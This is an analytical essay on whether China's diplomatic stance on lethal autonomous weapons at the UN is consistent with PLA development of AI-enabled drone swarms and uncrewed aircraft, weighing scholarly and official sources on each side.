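In one of the three tests, a swarm raced through four gates placed at random along its route, and scored more for flying faster, in closer formation and with more aircraft. In another, the drones docked in the air with a lead aircraft, as they would for recovery or refuelling. In the third, the swarm had to search an area containing real targets and decoys, tell them apart, locate them and hit the real ones, and it lost points for hitting a decoy. CETC said the air force would give priority to the winning technology in its own projects.

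The attack test shows how little China's proposed ban would have interfered with this work. The ban covers only weapons that kill regardless of target, whereas the contest rewarded swarms for choosing their targets well, so the drones that did best were furthest from the ban's definition. The ban would also have applied only to the use of weapons, and the contest was part of their development. Nothing in Ma's account suggests that the drones carried live weapons.

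The announcements did use "fully autonomous" in conflicting senses. For the contest's organisers, it meant that nobody intervened during the flight. In Geneva, if China's statement is read with its paper of the same week, it meant a weapon with all five traits. A listener who took the phrase in its ordinary sense would have wrongly thought that China wanted to ban the use of armed versions of these drones.

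The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. A government carefully managing its reputation would be unlikely to publicise the contest on the day it called for a ban. Either nobody coordinated the announcements, or officials saw no contradiction between them.

In October 2019, as Kania recounts, China told the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament that states needed a binding instrument on fully autonomous lethal weapons "in order to prevent automated killing by machines". In early November the air force announced a second swarm contest. The same month the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones to the Middle East advertised as capable of full autonomy, including targeted strikes. Kania thought Esper probably had in mind the Chinese company Ziyan. An arms maker's advertising is weak evidence of what its drones can do and even weaker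 evidence of what the PLA intends. But the episode suggests that the 2018 statement had not led China to restrain its manufacturers.

### Law as a weapon

Kania connects China's diplomacy with the PLA's doctrine of legal warfare (法律战), which treats law as a means of gaining an advantage over an opponent. In 2003 the PLA's revised regulations on political work, the system through which the Party controls and motivates the armed forces, listed legal warfare along with psychological warfare and public opinion warfare. The PLA calls these the "three warfares".

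Kania identifies two of the aims of legal warfare. One is to seize "legal principle superiority", which means persuading others that the law is on one's side and that the opponent is acting illegitimately. The other is "restriction through law", which means using legal rules to limit what the opponent can do. Its practitioners try to exploit legal frameworks without being constrained by them. In 2020 Kania added that some Chinese military scholars had criticised the ethics of American drone operations, but that the Chinese government might later cite the same operations as a precedent for its own.

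Kania offered China's record on cyber weapons as a parallel. Beijing repeatedly denounced American "cyber hegemonism" and called for cooperation while the PLA built up offensive capabilities in a new branch, the Strategic Support Force. In 2017 China reportedly rejected the final report of a UN expert group on information security, which contributed to the group's collapse. Kania asked whether China would use the autonomous weapons talks in the same way, to condemn the United States without restraining itself. But she also cited research by Iain Johnston showing that China since Mao has sometimes accepted arms control treaties that constrained it.

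Legal warfare explains only part of what China did in Geneva. China could hope to gain legitimacy by supporting a ban that the United States refused to discuss. But that ban would exempt nearly every real weapon, including American ones, so it would do little to restrict American forces. If China had mainly wanted to use law to limit those forces, it would have done better to propose a broad ban on developing weapons in which the United States was ahead, and then secretly evade it.

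It is also unclear how far the doctrine guides the diplomats. Legal warfare is part of the PLA's political work, but the Foreign Ministry prepares China's papers for Geneva. Kania suggests that the doctrine shaped those papers. This is a reasonable inference from the PLA's general approach to law, but nobody has produced an instruction to use the autonomous weapons talks in this way.

### Why the gains do not settle the motive

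A government can benefit from a policy it adopted for other reasons. For China's gains to count as evidence of hedging, its behaviour has to be more likely if it was hedging than if it was not.

The order of events is the strongest evidence of this kind. In December 2016 China proposed a binding protocol without defining the weapons. In July 2017 the government's AI development plan called for using more AI in military command and equipment, and that autumn Xi Jinping told the Party Congress to speed up the development of "military intelligentization", as Kania relates. China presented its five-part definition in April 2018, soon after its leaders had committed the PLA to AI.

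The timing of China's definition also has an innocent explanation. China had argued in 2016 that states must first agree on definitions. The first item on the agenda for April 2018 was how to characterise the weapons, and the chair had invited governments to send papers in advance. Argentina, Poland, Russia and the United States also sent papers, according to Wareham. But the agenda does not explain why China's definition was so narrow.

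Some Chinese delegates deny that China's definition of autonomous weapons is narrow. *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes research based on interviews in which they said that technology was advancing so fast that weapons with no human oversight might soon exist, especially in countries like the United States. If they were sincere, they wanted to prevent a real danger. But delegates have an interest in giving this answer, and it explains only part of the definition. Fear of weapons without oversight would justify the conditions on autonomy and termination, but not exempting a weapon that nobody supervises or can stop merely because it can tell one target from another.

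In its working paper, China (2022) repeated the call for self-restraint in research and development. It also asked for "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life cycle, which a state that was only hedging might have left out. These requests raise awkward questions about the PLA's own programmes, although they create no obligation that others could enforce.

Ellis looked for evidence of intent by comparing what China tells different audiences. Ellis coded 15 documents aimed at an international audience and 16 aimed at a domestic one, line by line, and concluded that China tailors its language to show commitment to international rules abroad while keeping its freedom to govern the weapons on its own terms at home. The comparison can show that the two sets of texts differ, but it is weaker evidence that anyone planned the difference, because different people wrote them.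 Ellis's thesis cites both Foreign Ministry statements and articles by individual writers in the PLA's newspaper, and such writers might sound different from diplomats in any country.

Chinese commentators make the same accusation against the United States. An analysis relayed by Geopolitechs in 2026 accuses Washington of keeping "strategic ambiguity" about autonomous weapons to preserve its freedom of action, and of posing as a responsible user of AI to shift pressure onto its competitors. The charge may well be true of both countries. If so, hedging is how great powers usually behave in arms talks, and China's wording is not evidence of unusual bad faith. Kania herself found no clear evidence that the PLA was more eager than other militaries to remove people from decisions. But critics have more reason to ask China what its support for a ban amounts to, because China took credit for that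 support while the United States rejected a ban.

### Diplomats and soldiers

The hedging argument assumes that someone in Beijing coordinates what diplomats say with what the PLA builds. But the Foreign Ministry may want a constructive record in Geneva while the PLA buys the weapons it thinks it needs, with neither paying much attention to the other. Kania allowed for this in 2018, warning that there might be "daylight" between the diplomatic effort and the military's approach.

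The arms control department of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs prepares China's positions, and the ministry publishes its statements on autonomous weapons in the department's section of its website. The PLA's role in drafting these positions is less clear. Wareham's report on the April 2018 session records what the Chinese delegation said but not who belonged to it, so it does not show whether PLA officers took part. Any officers who did might have helped write China's position, or might only have listened and reported back.

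The PLA's own vocabulary gives some support to the idea of separate lines. Kania compared the diplomats' list with the definition of an "AI weapon" (人工智能武器) in a 2011 official dictionary compiled by a PLA committee on terminology. In Kania's translation, the entry also describes such a weapon as often combining systems for gathering information, storing knowledge, assisting decisions and carrying out the mission.

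| | PLA dictionary, 2011 | China's diplomats, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Term defined | AI weapon | Lethal autonomous weapons system |
| Choice of targets | Distinguishes enemy targets | Kills regardless of target |
| Human role | Acts automatically, but may include systems that assist decisions | No human intervention or control during the entire task |
| Stopping it | Not mentioned | Impossible once started |
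| Learning | Not mentioned | Learns and expands its functions beyond human expectations |

The definitions differ most on the choice of targets. The PLA's lexicographers included the ability to distinguish targets in their definition of an intelligent weapon, whereas the diplomats included the lack of that ability in their definition of an autonomous one. According to Kania, Chinese officers and engineers also tend to write about "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons", while "autonomous weapons" is more common in Chinese writing about the international debate.

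The difference between the two definitions is weaker evidence of hedging than it may look. The dictionary came out three years before the Geneva talks began, so it cannot have been written to get round a ban. It also gave officers a technical term for a whole class of weapons, whereas the diplomats were defining the weapons that states might give up. A government can reasonably have a broad term for the class and a narrow one for the part it wants to prohibit. Chinese military thinking has also changed since 2011, as Kania pointed out.

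The lack of a common rule for China's diplomats and military is better evidence that they follow separate lines. In the United States, a Defense Department directive regulates the development of autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. American officers and diplomats can therefore work from the same text. Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent in 2020, and the Central Military Commission had not published a policy on military AI. If the PLA had taken the diplomats' definition seriously, one might have expected public instructions telling officers and engineers how to apply it.

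Other facts suggest that China's diplomats and weapons planners are not so independent of each other. Both ultimately answer to the Party and to Xi Jinping. Mako's *Compliance by Design III* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes the Party's reach into the arms industry. Party committees inside the state-owned manufacturers shape their priorities, and exports of military items need approval from both the cabinet and the Central Military Commission. Mako writes that such a system could, in theory, enforce the same legal standards from research through to production. A government with this much control could also align its diplomacy with its weapons programmes, but Mako's evidence concerns the Party's power over companies and does not show that anyone uses that power to coordinate arms purchases with statements in Geneva.

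The content of China's proposals is stronger evidence of hedging. China's 2022 working paper (United Nations, 2022) described lethal autonomous weapons as a possible "tool to maintain national security" as well as a humanitarian concern, so its diplomats evidently had military needs in mind. Their proposed definition of these weapons also threatened nothing the PLA was known to want, which would be an unlikely coincidence if they had drafted it without regard for the PLA.

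The most likely explanation lies somewhere between a central plan and complete separation of the Foreign Ministry from the PLA. The ministry drafts positions that will look good in Geneva and avoids any that the PLA would oppose. This process requires no secret strategy and could easily produce two clumsy announcements on the same day. For other governments, the result is much the same as deliberate hedging, because China's diplomats offer to give up only what its armed forces do not mind losing. The difference matters mainly to those who want to change China's position. They would have to persuade the leadership to abandon a deliberate plan, but if the ministry is only avoiding a quarrel with the PLA, they may make more progress by talking to the PLA directly.

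### What hedging would look like from here

If China is hedging, the PLA's weapons should become steadily more autonomous while always lacking at least one of the five traits. CETC, the company behind the 2018 contest, demonstrated such a system, the Atlas swarm, in March 2026. According to the Lieber Institute, one operator directs up to 96 drones, and the company claims that their software can distinguish targets, divide up tasks and strike. The swarm would not meet China's definition because it has an operator and discriminates between targets.

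The swarm is weak evidence of hedging, because China would build the same one if it had been honest about which weapons it would keep. Stronger evidence would be whether its weapons meet the conditions it set in 2022 for acceptable weapons, above all that people must be able to suspend them at any time. If the policy is sincere, the PLA should build its weapons to meet those conditions even where that makes them less effective, for example by having a drone break off its attack when jamming cuts the radio link. If China is hedging, it would let the drone continue the attack.

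If China is hedging, we would expect it to support general statements about human control in UN votes, and to abstain on or oppose texts that might cover its own weapons. We would expect it to take its boldest positions when it can count on the United States or Russia to block the result. If the diplomats and the PLA were instead acting independently, the pattern would be less consistent, and China would sometimes vote for language that its own programmes contradicted.

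If China is hedging, it would keep supporting a binding instrument in principle while asking for agreement on definitions first. It would also resist inspections and any widening of the five-part definition, and keep the talks in a body where it has a veto. In its 2025 working paper, China described the CCW's role as "irreplaceable", which fits this pattern. In his March 2026 Lieber Institute article, Mako predicted small changes to the rolling text that year, perhaps with modest concessions on the wording about human judgement, and no real shift by Beijing. The outcome was close to that. But Russia and the United States were among those who insisted on weakening the September text, so China did not have to show whether it would have blocked a stronger one alone.

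A Chinese concession would count as evidence against hedging only if it put the PLA at some disadvantage. For example, China could accept a ban on weapons with only three or four of the traits, agree to let others inspect its software, or publish a directive that binds its own officers. The most persuasive step would be to support a rule that stopped a weapon the PLA was already building.

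## The case that China's policy is consistent

Chinese diplomats deny that they have defined autonomous weapons narrowly. For *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (2023), Qiao-Franco and Bode interviewed delegates to the GGE who thought that weapons without any human oversight might soon exist, especially in countries like the United States, and who did not consider a ban on such weapons narrow. Jinghan Zeng, a professor of China studies at Lancaster University, told a September 2023 hearing of the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that Chinese diplomats "do not think it is narrow; they think it is necessary" (*Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023).

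On this view, the PLA's drones are consistent with what Chinese diplomats have said, because China has offered to give up only weapons that people cannot control.

### What the interviews show

Qiao-Franco and Bode asked how China could repeatedly support a ban on autonomous weapons while promoting such a narrow definition of them. They used practice theory, an approach in international relations that looks for norms in what people routinely do as well as in what governments declare. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the approach with air defence systems. Operators often have only a short time to veto an attack. As armed forces get used to this, such limited control comes to seem normal, regardless of what diplomats say in Geneva.

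Qiao-Franco and Bode examined Chinese practices in the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy. They found that these practices pull China's position on autonomous weapons in different directions. They also concluded that China uses its narrow definition of autonomous weapons to separate them from the uses of AI it considers "beneficial". This fits what the delegates told them, since a government can sincerely want to ban one kind of weapon without casting suspicion on other uses of AI.

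But Qiao-Franco and Bode call China's position "ambivalent". Zeng went further and told the Lords that China has no coherent definition, because its diplomats, companies and armed forces have different interests. Zeng said that even within the PLA, some people want to put human control first, while others hope to gain an advantage over the United States by removing people wherever possible. The interviews are therefore useful evidence of what Chinese diplomats think, but little evidence of what the PLA intends.

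China's diplomats have a better case when they insist on settling definitions first. Zeng counted about 12 definitions of autonomous weapons among states and international organisations. Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023) found that governments also disagree about what human control of a weapon involves, both technically and in how people make decisions. Their Tsinghua University report on the coalition politics of human control, *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治*, describes the clearest split as between developed countries led by the United States and a coalition of 13 developing countries. China's demand may delay a treaty, but it addresses a disagreement that China did not create.

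### What China has and has not promised

The first argument for consistency is that the rules China proposed in 2016 and 2018 covered only the use of autonomous weapons, so China does not break its promises when the PLA builds them.

Some researchers think that China has gone further than this. Bode and colleagues read the Foreign Ministry's 2021 paper as support for a global agreement not to develop fully autonomous weapons that people cannot suspend at any time. In *Hoe China jojoot met AI*, an article in Leiden University's newspaper Mare, Qiao-Franco likewise says that China pressed at the UN for binding rules against developing weapons beyond human control. The ministry asked states in the 2021 paper to try to ensure that people could suspend their weapons, but it did not propose a treaty requiring this. Even if it had, China would not have been promising to follow the rule alone before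 other states agreed to be bound by it.

China has also said openly that it will develop military AI, most recently in a November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). The white paper says that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". In the same sentence, it says that China "advances its military intelligence" in line with worldwide military trends and its own defence needs. This evidently means adding AI to its forces. In a working paper for the CCW the same month, China (2025) asked for a balance between "legitimate military security needs" and humanitarian concerns. China takes a similar line on nuclear weapons, which it pledges never to use first but continues to modernise.

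All this is candid, but it rules out very little. A country that builds whatever the worldwide trend requires will behave much like one in an arms race. China also decides for itself what counts as defence. It regards Taiwan as part of its territory, so it would call a war over the island defensive. Zeng told the Lords that Taiwan takes up most of China's military strategy and resources.

The white paper also shows how low a priority the ban has become. On outer space, the government called for a legally binding treaty and pointed to the draft it had written with Russia. On military AI, it asked only for a "governance framework" based on broad consensus. It mentioned its work in the GGE but not the five traits or a ban on autonomous weapons. The Foreign Ministry had supported a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature" only a month earlier, so the omission is not a retreat. But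 if the government had thought uncontrollable weapons were about to appear, it might have mentioned the ban.

Chinese officials are emphatic about human control. According to the white paper, people must bear ultimate responsibility, and all relevant weapons must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI* reports that the ministry has spoken of ensuring "absolute human control". Both statements describe how weapons ought to work, and only imply that the PLA has no weapon beyond human control. In 2023 Zeng thought that most Chinese systems were probably not fully autonomous and that people still had a large part in running them, but knew of no public information on newer developments.

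### Why China would not hold back alone

China's reasons for wanting a ban are partly strategic. Bode and colleagues found that China is mainly concerned about technologically stronger states, which might use autonomous weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony", as the Foreign Ministry put it in 2021. Many Chinese analysts came to see the United States as the leader in this kind of warfare after it defeated Iraq quickly in 1991 and later used drones across the Middle East. A ban would restrain the United States, but without one, China would take a risk by stopping development while the United States continued. A state in this position can sincerely want a treaty while building the weapons.

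Chinese arms control experts thought early on that such a treaty was unlikely. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) compares military AI to electricity, which no country could be banned from using, and predicts an "algorithm race" that the major powers are unlikely to limit by agreement. The association wrote that people remain the ultimate decision makers, but that once hypersonic weapons and swarms arrived, people would react too slowly and fights between autonomous systems might be "the only way out". People probably could not control each attack in such a war, although they could still decide whether to start it.

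Chinese officials and state media have long accused the United States of using military AI to dominate others. *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021), a December People's Daily commentary printed in China Daily, argued that Washington saw the technology as a tool for maintaining hegemony and that American drone attacks often killed civilians. The 2025 white paper complains of "a certain country", evidently the United States, that seeks absolute strategic superiority and has withdrawn from arms control treaties.

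The criticism became sharper in 2026. On 3 March a Chinese reporter asked about reports that the Pentagon was discussing AI tools with American companies to find weaknesses in China's power grids and other networks. The reporter quoted someone familiar with the Pentagon's thinking, who called the American plans a response to what was "coming out of China". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), that the United States had long been the main source of instability in cyberspace, so each country was citing the other's programme as a reason for its own.

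Eight days later Jiang Bin, a Defence Ministry spokesperson, answered a question about reports that the US military had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran and had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' technology. AFP's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026) reports that Washington had blacklisted the AI company Anthropic for refusing to let the government use its Claude model for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that Jiang objected to unrestricted military use of AI, to using it to violate other countries' sovereignty, and to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* gives a fuller text, in which Jiang warned that the dystopia of the film *The Terminator* could come true.

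Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in the Asia Society newsletter *PLA Watch #18*, call this criticism hypocritical because the PLA is pursuing AI-enabled warfare and will almost certainly use it. But they also report that Chinese military writers consistently stress human control. Some warn of a "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors make people stop trusting AI-assisted decisions and so undermine commanders' authority. Jiang condemned military AI only when it is used without limits, for aggression, or with too much influence over decisions. The charge of hypocrisy therefore depends on whether the PLA would observe those limits in a war of its own, and on how much influence China would consider too much.

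Fear of the United States explains why China would build autonomous weapons before a treaty exists, but not which ones it would refuse to build. If American forces acquired a weapon with all five traits in China's definition of lethal autonomous weapons, the same fear would justify China building one too. A treaty that banned only the use of such weapons would let both countries keep them.

### An army that must obey the Party

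The Communist Party has its own reason to reject weapons it cannot stop. It built the PLA on centralised command and has always insisted that the army obey the Party and not develop any independence. Zeng illustrated this to the Lords with an early Chinese chatbot that gave answers about socialist values that the government did not like. He asked how the Party would keep full control if the military adopted a similar system.

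Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, compares the PLA's problem to "squaring the circle", because the PLA wants the benefits of autonomous weapons but the Party demands absolute control over the army. When an operator hands a weapon over to its software, nobody in the chain of command directs it for a time, and Metcalf judges this unacceptable under current PLA doctrine.

The PLA's own publications give this argument some support. In March 2021 its newspaper, PLA Daily, printed a debate between two writers. Liang argued that unmanned systems would eventually carry out nearly all combat. Hong replied that people must keep the "right to fire" and must control the fighting even on an unmanned battlefield. In 2019, specialists at the PLA Academy of Military Science had warned of a self-evolving superintelligence that might end up controlling society. This resembles the self-evolving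 weapon in China's Geneva definition, so the diplomats were not alone in worrying about such systems. However, the specialists wrote a year after China published the definition and may have taken the idea from it.

Chinese scholars outside the armed forces have similar worries. Those discussed in an article on the American website Lawfare feared that people might lose control of autonomous systems and a conflict might then escalate.

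But Metcalf found that none of the PLA sources on AI ethics discussed the Party. Their arguments were based on the law of war, accountability and military effectiveness. Metcalf suggests that they may have taken the Party's role for granted, which is plausible in a newspaper that the Party vets. Even so, the link between Party control and restraint is largely an inference by outside observers. PLA authors also tend to raise concerns by summarising Western research, because recommending a policy is the Party's job. This makes it hard to know which concerns are their own.

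However, a leadership that distrusts its soldiers might prefer weapons that need fewer of them, as long as it can switch them off, because a machine does not refuse orders, defect or doubt the Party. Zeng noted that the PLA selects its people for both political loyalty and technical expertise, and asked which it would put first as AI makes expertise more important.

Party control therefore gives China a reason to want weapons that its commanders can stop, but much less reason to want a person to judge each target. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) maps Chinese official, military and academic writing on the subject and identifies "Party-led human control" as one of its defining principles. In the Geneva talks, many delegations want human control to protect civilians. The control the Party needs mainly protects the leadership from its own weapons,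 and a drone under such control may still attack the wrong target even if it obeys every recall order.

### Consistent but empty?

Critics think that China's policy may be consistent but that its ban would achieve nothing, because China could keep to it without giving anything up. Zeng reported the diplomats' view sympathetically but thought that they had set the bar too high. Zeng asked the Lords "so what are we going to ban?", saying that no known weapon meets the condition that nobody can stop it.

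The diplomats answer that states should ban such weapons before they exist, as they did with blinding lasers. That is a fair reply to the complaint that no such weapon exists, but not to the complaint that nobody wants one, because a preventive ban only helps if someone would otherwise build the weapon.

Defenders of the policy can also point out that, besides the ban, China wants states to regulate the weapons it considers acceptable and keep them under human control. This is the better reply, because it covers weapons that armed forces do want. But each state would apply the rules to itself. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Mako adds that weapons with substantial autonomy might still fail to distinguish civilians from fighters. It would then be harder to say who was responsible if the only safeguard was "appropriate" human involvement.

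Much of the dispute comes from people using "consistent" in different senses. **Literal consistency** means that China's statements do not contradict one another or its actions. China does fairly well by this standard, because it never promised to halt development and has said that it will continue. It does less well over time, since its treatment of indiscriminate killing changed between 2016 and 2018. Qiao-Franco told Mare that China's attitude changes constantly. A government can change its mind without contradicting itself, but it has then had several policies rather than a single consistent one.

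The policy is **consistent with its purpose** if it would do what China says it is for. In its 2025 working paper, China called for military AI to comply with humanitarian law and for states to "strive to minimize collateral casualties". Its proposed ban would do little to achieve this. In 2016, China objected that autonomous weapons make war cheaper and blur responsibility for deaths. Those objections apply equally to a drone that hunts only armoured vehicles, but the ban would not cover such a drone. The policy serves its stated purpose only if China treats its conditions for acceptable weapons as binding on the PLA.

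**Sincerity** means that Chinese officials believe what they say and intend to act on it. The interviews are some evidence that the diplomats believe what they say. But if they expected weapons without oversight to appear soon, they would probably be in a hurry, and Bode and colleagues, who attended GGE meetings, saw no clear sense of urgency from the Chinese delegation about a binding instrument. The delegates may have believed in the danger but known that Russia and the United States would block a treaty. They may also have had instructions not to push for one.

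China can be consistent in one of these senses and not in the others. A diplomat may, for example, sincerely defend a ban that protects nobody. A government that wanted to keep its options open would also be literally consistent, because it would choose promises it would never have to break. China's literal consistency is therefore not enough to show that it is not hedging.

### What this view predicts

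If human control is really China's policy, it should appear in the rules for China's own forces. Bode and colleagues found no public Chinese law or other measure against developing autonomous weapons. Zeng told the Lords that China had issued new regulations on ordering military equipment in 2021 and on testing it in 2022, and was drafting others on quality. None was specifically about autonomy, but the government could add to them a requirement that operators be able to stop every weapon, and test for it. A published rule requiring human control would be strong evidence that China's policy is consistent, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against this because China keeps many military rules secret.

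China should also hold its arms exporters to the same standard. In the State Council Information Office's white paper, the government says China's military exports must serve the buyer's legitimate self-defence without harming regional stability, and that it takes measures against the spread of military AI. If a Chinese company sold a drone that its buyers could not stop and the government did nothing, the policy would not be consistent even in the literal sense.

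If China's policy is consistent, its criticism of other countries should be even-handed too. Jiang criticised the United States in March 2026 in answer to a question about it, so the choice of country proves little. But China would also have to object if Russia used a weapon that chose its own targets and could not be recalled.

The two views differ most over what will happen as the PLA catches up. China's interest in a ban should fade as the gap closes if its main aim is to restrain a stronger rival. If it objects to the weapons themselves, its support should survive military parity, and it should become more willing to accept limits on weapons it has. If Washington ever offered such limits, China would have reason to accept them if it had been building the weapons only because the United States was, but would be more likely to ask for further talks on definitions if it was hedging.

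Metcalf expects the PLA to adopt lethal autonomous weapons once it has solved the problem of control, whatever China says in public. If China's policy is read as consistent, adopting these weapons would not contradict it, provided that PLA commanders could still recall them.

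## Whether the PLA's own weapons would fall under China's ban

Whether China is hedging or following a consistent policy depends largely on how the PLA's weapons work. China's statements about human control mean little if some of these weapons pick targets and attack with nobody able to call them back. If people still choose the targets, China's diplomatic position and military practice are closer than critics think. Public evidence shows much about what the PLA wants and what manufacturers advertise, but very little about what the software does once a weapon is in the air.

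### How AI is meant to speed up a battle

In Chinese doctrine, intelligentization overlaps with two earlier phases, informatization and, before that, mechanization, which gives the PLA its tanks, ships and aircraft. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), the official goal for 2027 is to speed up all three together. How the PLA means to fight with AI is less clear. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), noted that the PLA had published no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and deliberately kept the term vague.

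The PLA concept with the best available outline is Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, which PLA texts have described since 2021 as the core operational concept. Under this concept, a network of sensors, computers and communications puts units from every service under a centralised command. AI sorts the sensor data and looks for weak points in the opposing force, such as a radar on which several missile batteries depend. Commanders then combine whatever forces can reach that point, from aircraft to cyber units. The U.S. Department of Defense believes the PLA developed the concept with a war against the United States in mind.

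AI is supposed to save time at each stage. By the end of 2024, China had more than 500 satellites that could gather intelligence, and the PLA is fielding technology that automatically detects and tracks objects from orbit. In command posts, software would compare courses of action and suggest which unit should attack which target. During the attack, drones would divide the targets among themselves and adjust if some drones were lost. According to Bresnick, Chinese strategists expect AI to shorten the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which would let the PLA strike before its opponent could react.

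They disagree on how much of this cycle humans should control. The CNA study found that most accept looser control in tactical fighting. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* reports that PLA writers fear losing control of AI on the battlefield and so repeatedly stress that a human must stay involved.

*关注无人精确毁伤作战*, an October 2026 article in PLA Daily by Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng, goes much further towards autonomy. It describes "unmanned precision destruction", in which drones and other uncrewed systems do most of the fighting. The machines locate a target, software assesses it, and the machines attack it and measure the damage. Wang and Yan think older, human-led methods of attack no longer suit the pace of a war between great powers. They want swarms to depend less on orders from the rear and get better at judging, allocating and attacking targets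 on their own. If the enemy cuts a communications link, the remaining drones should reorganise and fight on. The targets include command centres, air defences and the enemy's "war potential", a term that could cover factories and power stations. Wang and Yan do not discuss civilians or the law of war, or say who would approve an attack.

The article is commentary, not doctrine, and PLA Daily has also printed the opposite view, for example in its 2021 debate about people's "right to fire". But the PLA's own newspaper published the article seven months after the Defence Ministry had warned against letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions.

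The war in Ukraine adds to the pressure for speed. China studies the war more systematically than any other outside power, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026), though it can learn only so much without fighting in it. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) describes PLA Daily writers who think drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command. They point to Delta, software that gives Ukrainian units a shared live picture of the battlefield and helps officers near the front decide for themselves. American analysts doubt that the Party will let Chinese officers do the same. If the analysts are right, the PLA could still gain speed by automating more of the decision, because a central authority can approve a weapon's software in advance.

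### What a display can prove

Most of what outsiders know about these weapons comes from parades, arms fairs and state television. Defense News' *The PLA super-sizes its weapons displays it at China’s biennial air show* (2026) predicted an unusually large arsenal at the December 2026 airshow in Zhuhai, meant to impress the Chinese public, foreign governments and possible buyers. A display can show that an aircraft exists, and sometimes that it flies, but not who or what chooses its targets. In August 2026 China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026) showed army drones scouting and striking an uncrewed boat, but the footage would look the same whether a soldier or a program had selected the boat.

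The military parade of September 2025 left similar questions open. One of its new drones reappeared at Zhuhai in December 2026 beside a stealth drone that the public had apparently never seen. *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* (Liang, 2026) reports that Chinese internet users were still guessing what the two were for, with suggestions including combat escorts, reconnaissance aircraft and target drones, which other aircraft shoot at in training. The public therefore still could not be sure that the drone from the parade was a weapon.

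In a December 2025 report, the U.S. Department of Defense examined developmental uncrewed systems that China had advertised as using AI to navigate and coordinate with one another. It found that these "generally still require human operators" to program fixed targets beforehand, steer by remote control or supply extensive inputs. It considered the AI features shown at Zhuhai in 2024 to be either aspirations or modest abilities for narrow tasks. That judgement is persuasive because the department justifies its own budget partly by the Chinese threat and has little reason to play it down. But it describes 2024, and several important demonstrations have taken place since.

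### Drone swarms

CETC's Atlas swarm is the best documented of the newer systems. It has a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle, and state television broadcast its March 2026 demonstration. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarises a September article in which a CETC research institute assessed Chinese swarms in general. The institute wrote that an effective swarm must be able to survive, understand its surroundings, plan, carry out its mission and learn.

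CETC makes its largest claims for swarms of identical drones, which it says can screen targets on their own, see through camouflage and fix a target's position by combining data from several aircraft. It says they can also assign tasks among themselves, change formation and recover from losses, jamming and broken communications, and that they support the full sequence from reconnaissance to strike and damage assessment. If all this is true, software can carry out every step of an attack. CETC does not say whether a person has to approve the strike. The Atlas's single operator could hardly study the images from 96 drones, so any approval probably covers a group of targets or a whole mission.

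CETC acknowledges that swarms still have difficulty detecting small targets in cluttered surroundings, and that it has not worked out how to combine air, ground and sea machines in one swarm. It also complains of duplicated projects and too much hype in the industry. These admissions are more credible than its claims of success, although they also help CETC argue for more research and testing.

Autonomy may also reach the PLA as software for drones it already has. Feihong, a subsidiary of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), has developed a mission management system called Hongshan. In 2024 it demonstrated coordinated swarm flights. *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026) reports that the new version is meant to connect drones, ground vehicles and boats of different types and to use AI to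 complete several tasks. No outsider has confirmed these advertised abilities. If they are real, a drone's appearance will reveal even less about its autonomy, because the same aircraft could fly with or without the system.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

Feihong also makes the FH-97A, a "loyal wingman", or uncrewed aircraft that accompanies crewed fighters. *China's FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft* (Newdick, 2026) traces its development from a 2021 display model, which closely resembled the American XQ-58A Valkyrie, through a redesign in 2022. In December 2026, what appeared to be a full-size aircraft, different again in shape, was at Zhuhai, and photographs show one taking off from a runway. The FH-97A is therefore real and in flight testing, but the photographs do not show it releasing a weapon or choosing what to attack.

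It is also unclear how much the aircraft would do without its human partner. The 2024 exhibits at Zhuhai included a model of a two-seat J-20 stealth fighter that could control loyal wingmen. Presumably the second crew member would choose the target, or at least the area to search, and the drone would handle the flying and perhaps the search. The U.S. Department of Defense counted the more advanced AI for such wingmen among China's future ambitions.

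Other designs are at an earlier stage. In *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations*, Fan and Liang (2026) report seeing models of a light fighter that would come in crewed and uncrewed versions. A Chinese military commentator told them that there was no known precedent for building both on one production line. The aircraft is still a concept, and its degree of autonomy can only be guessed.

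### Drone carriers and ground robots

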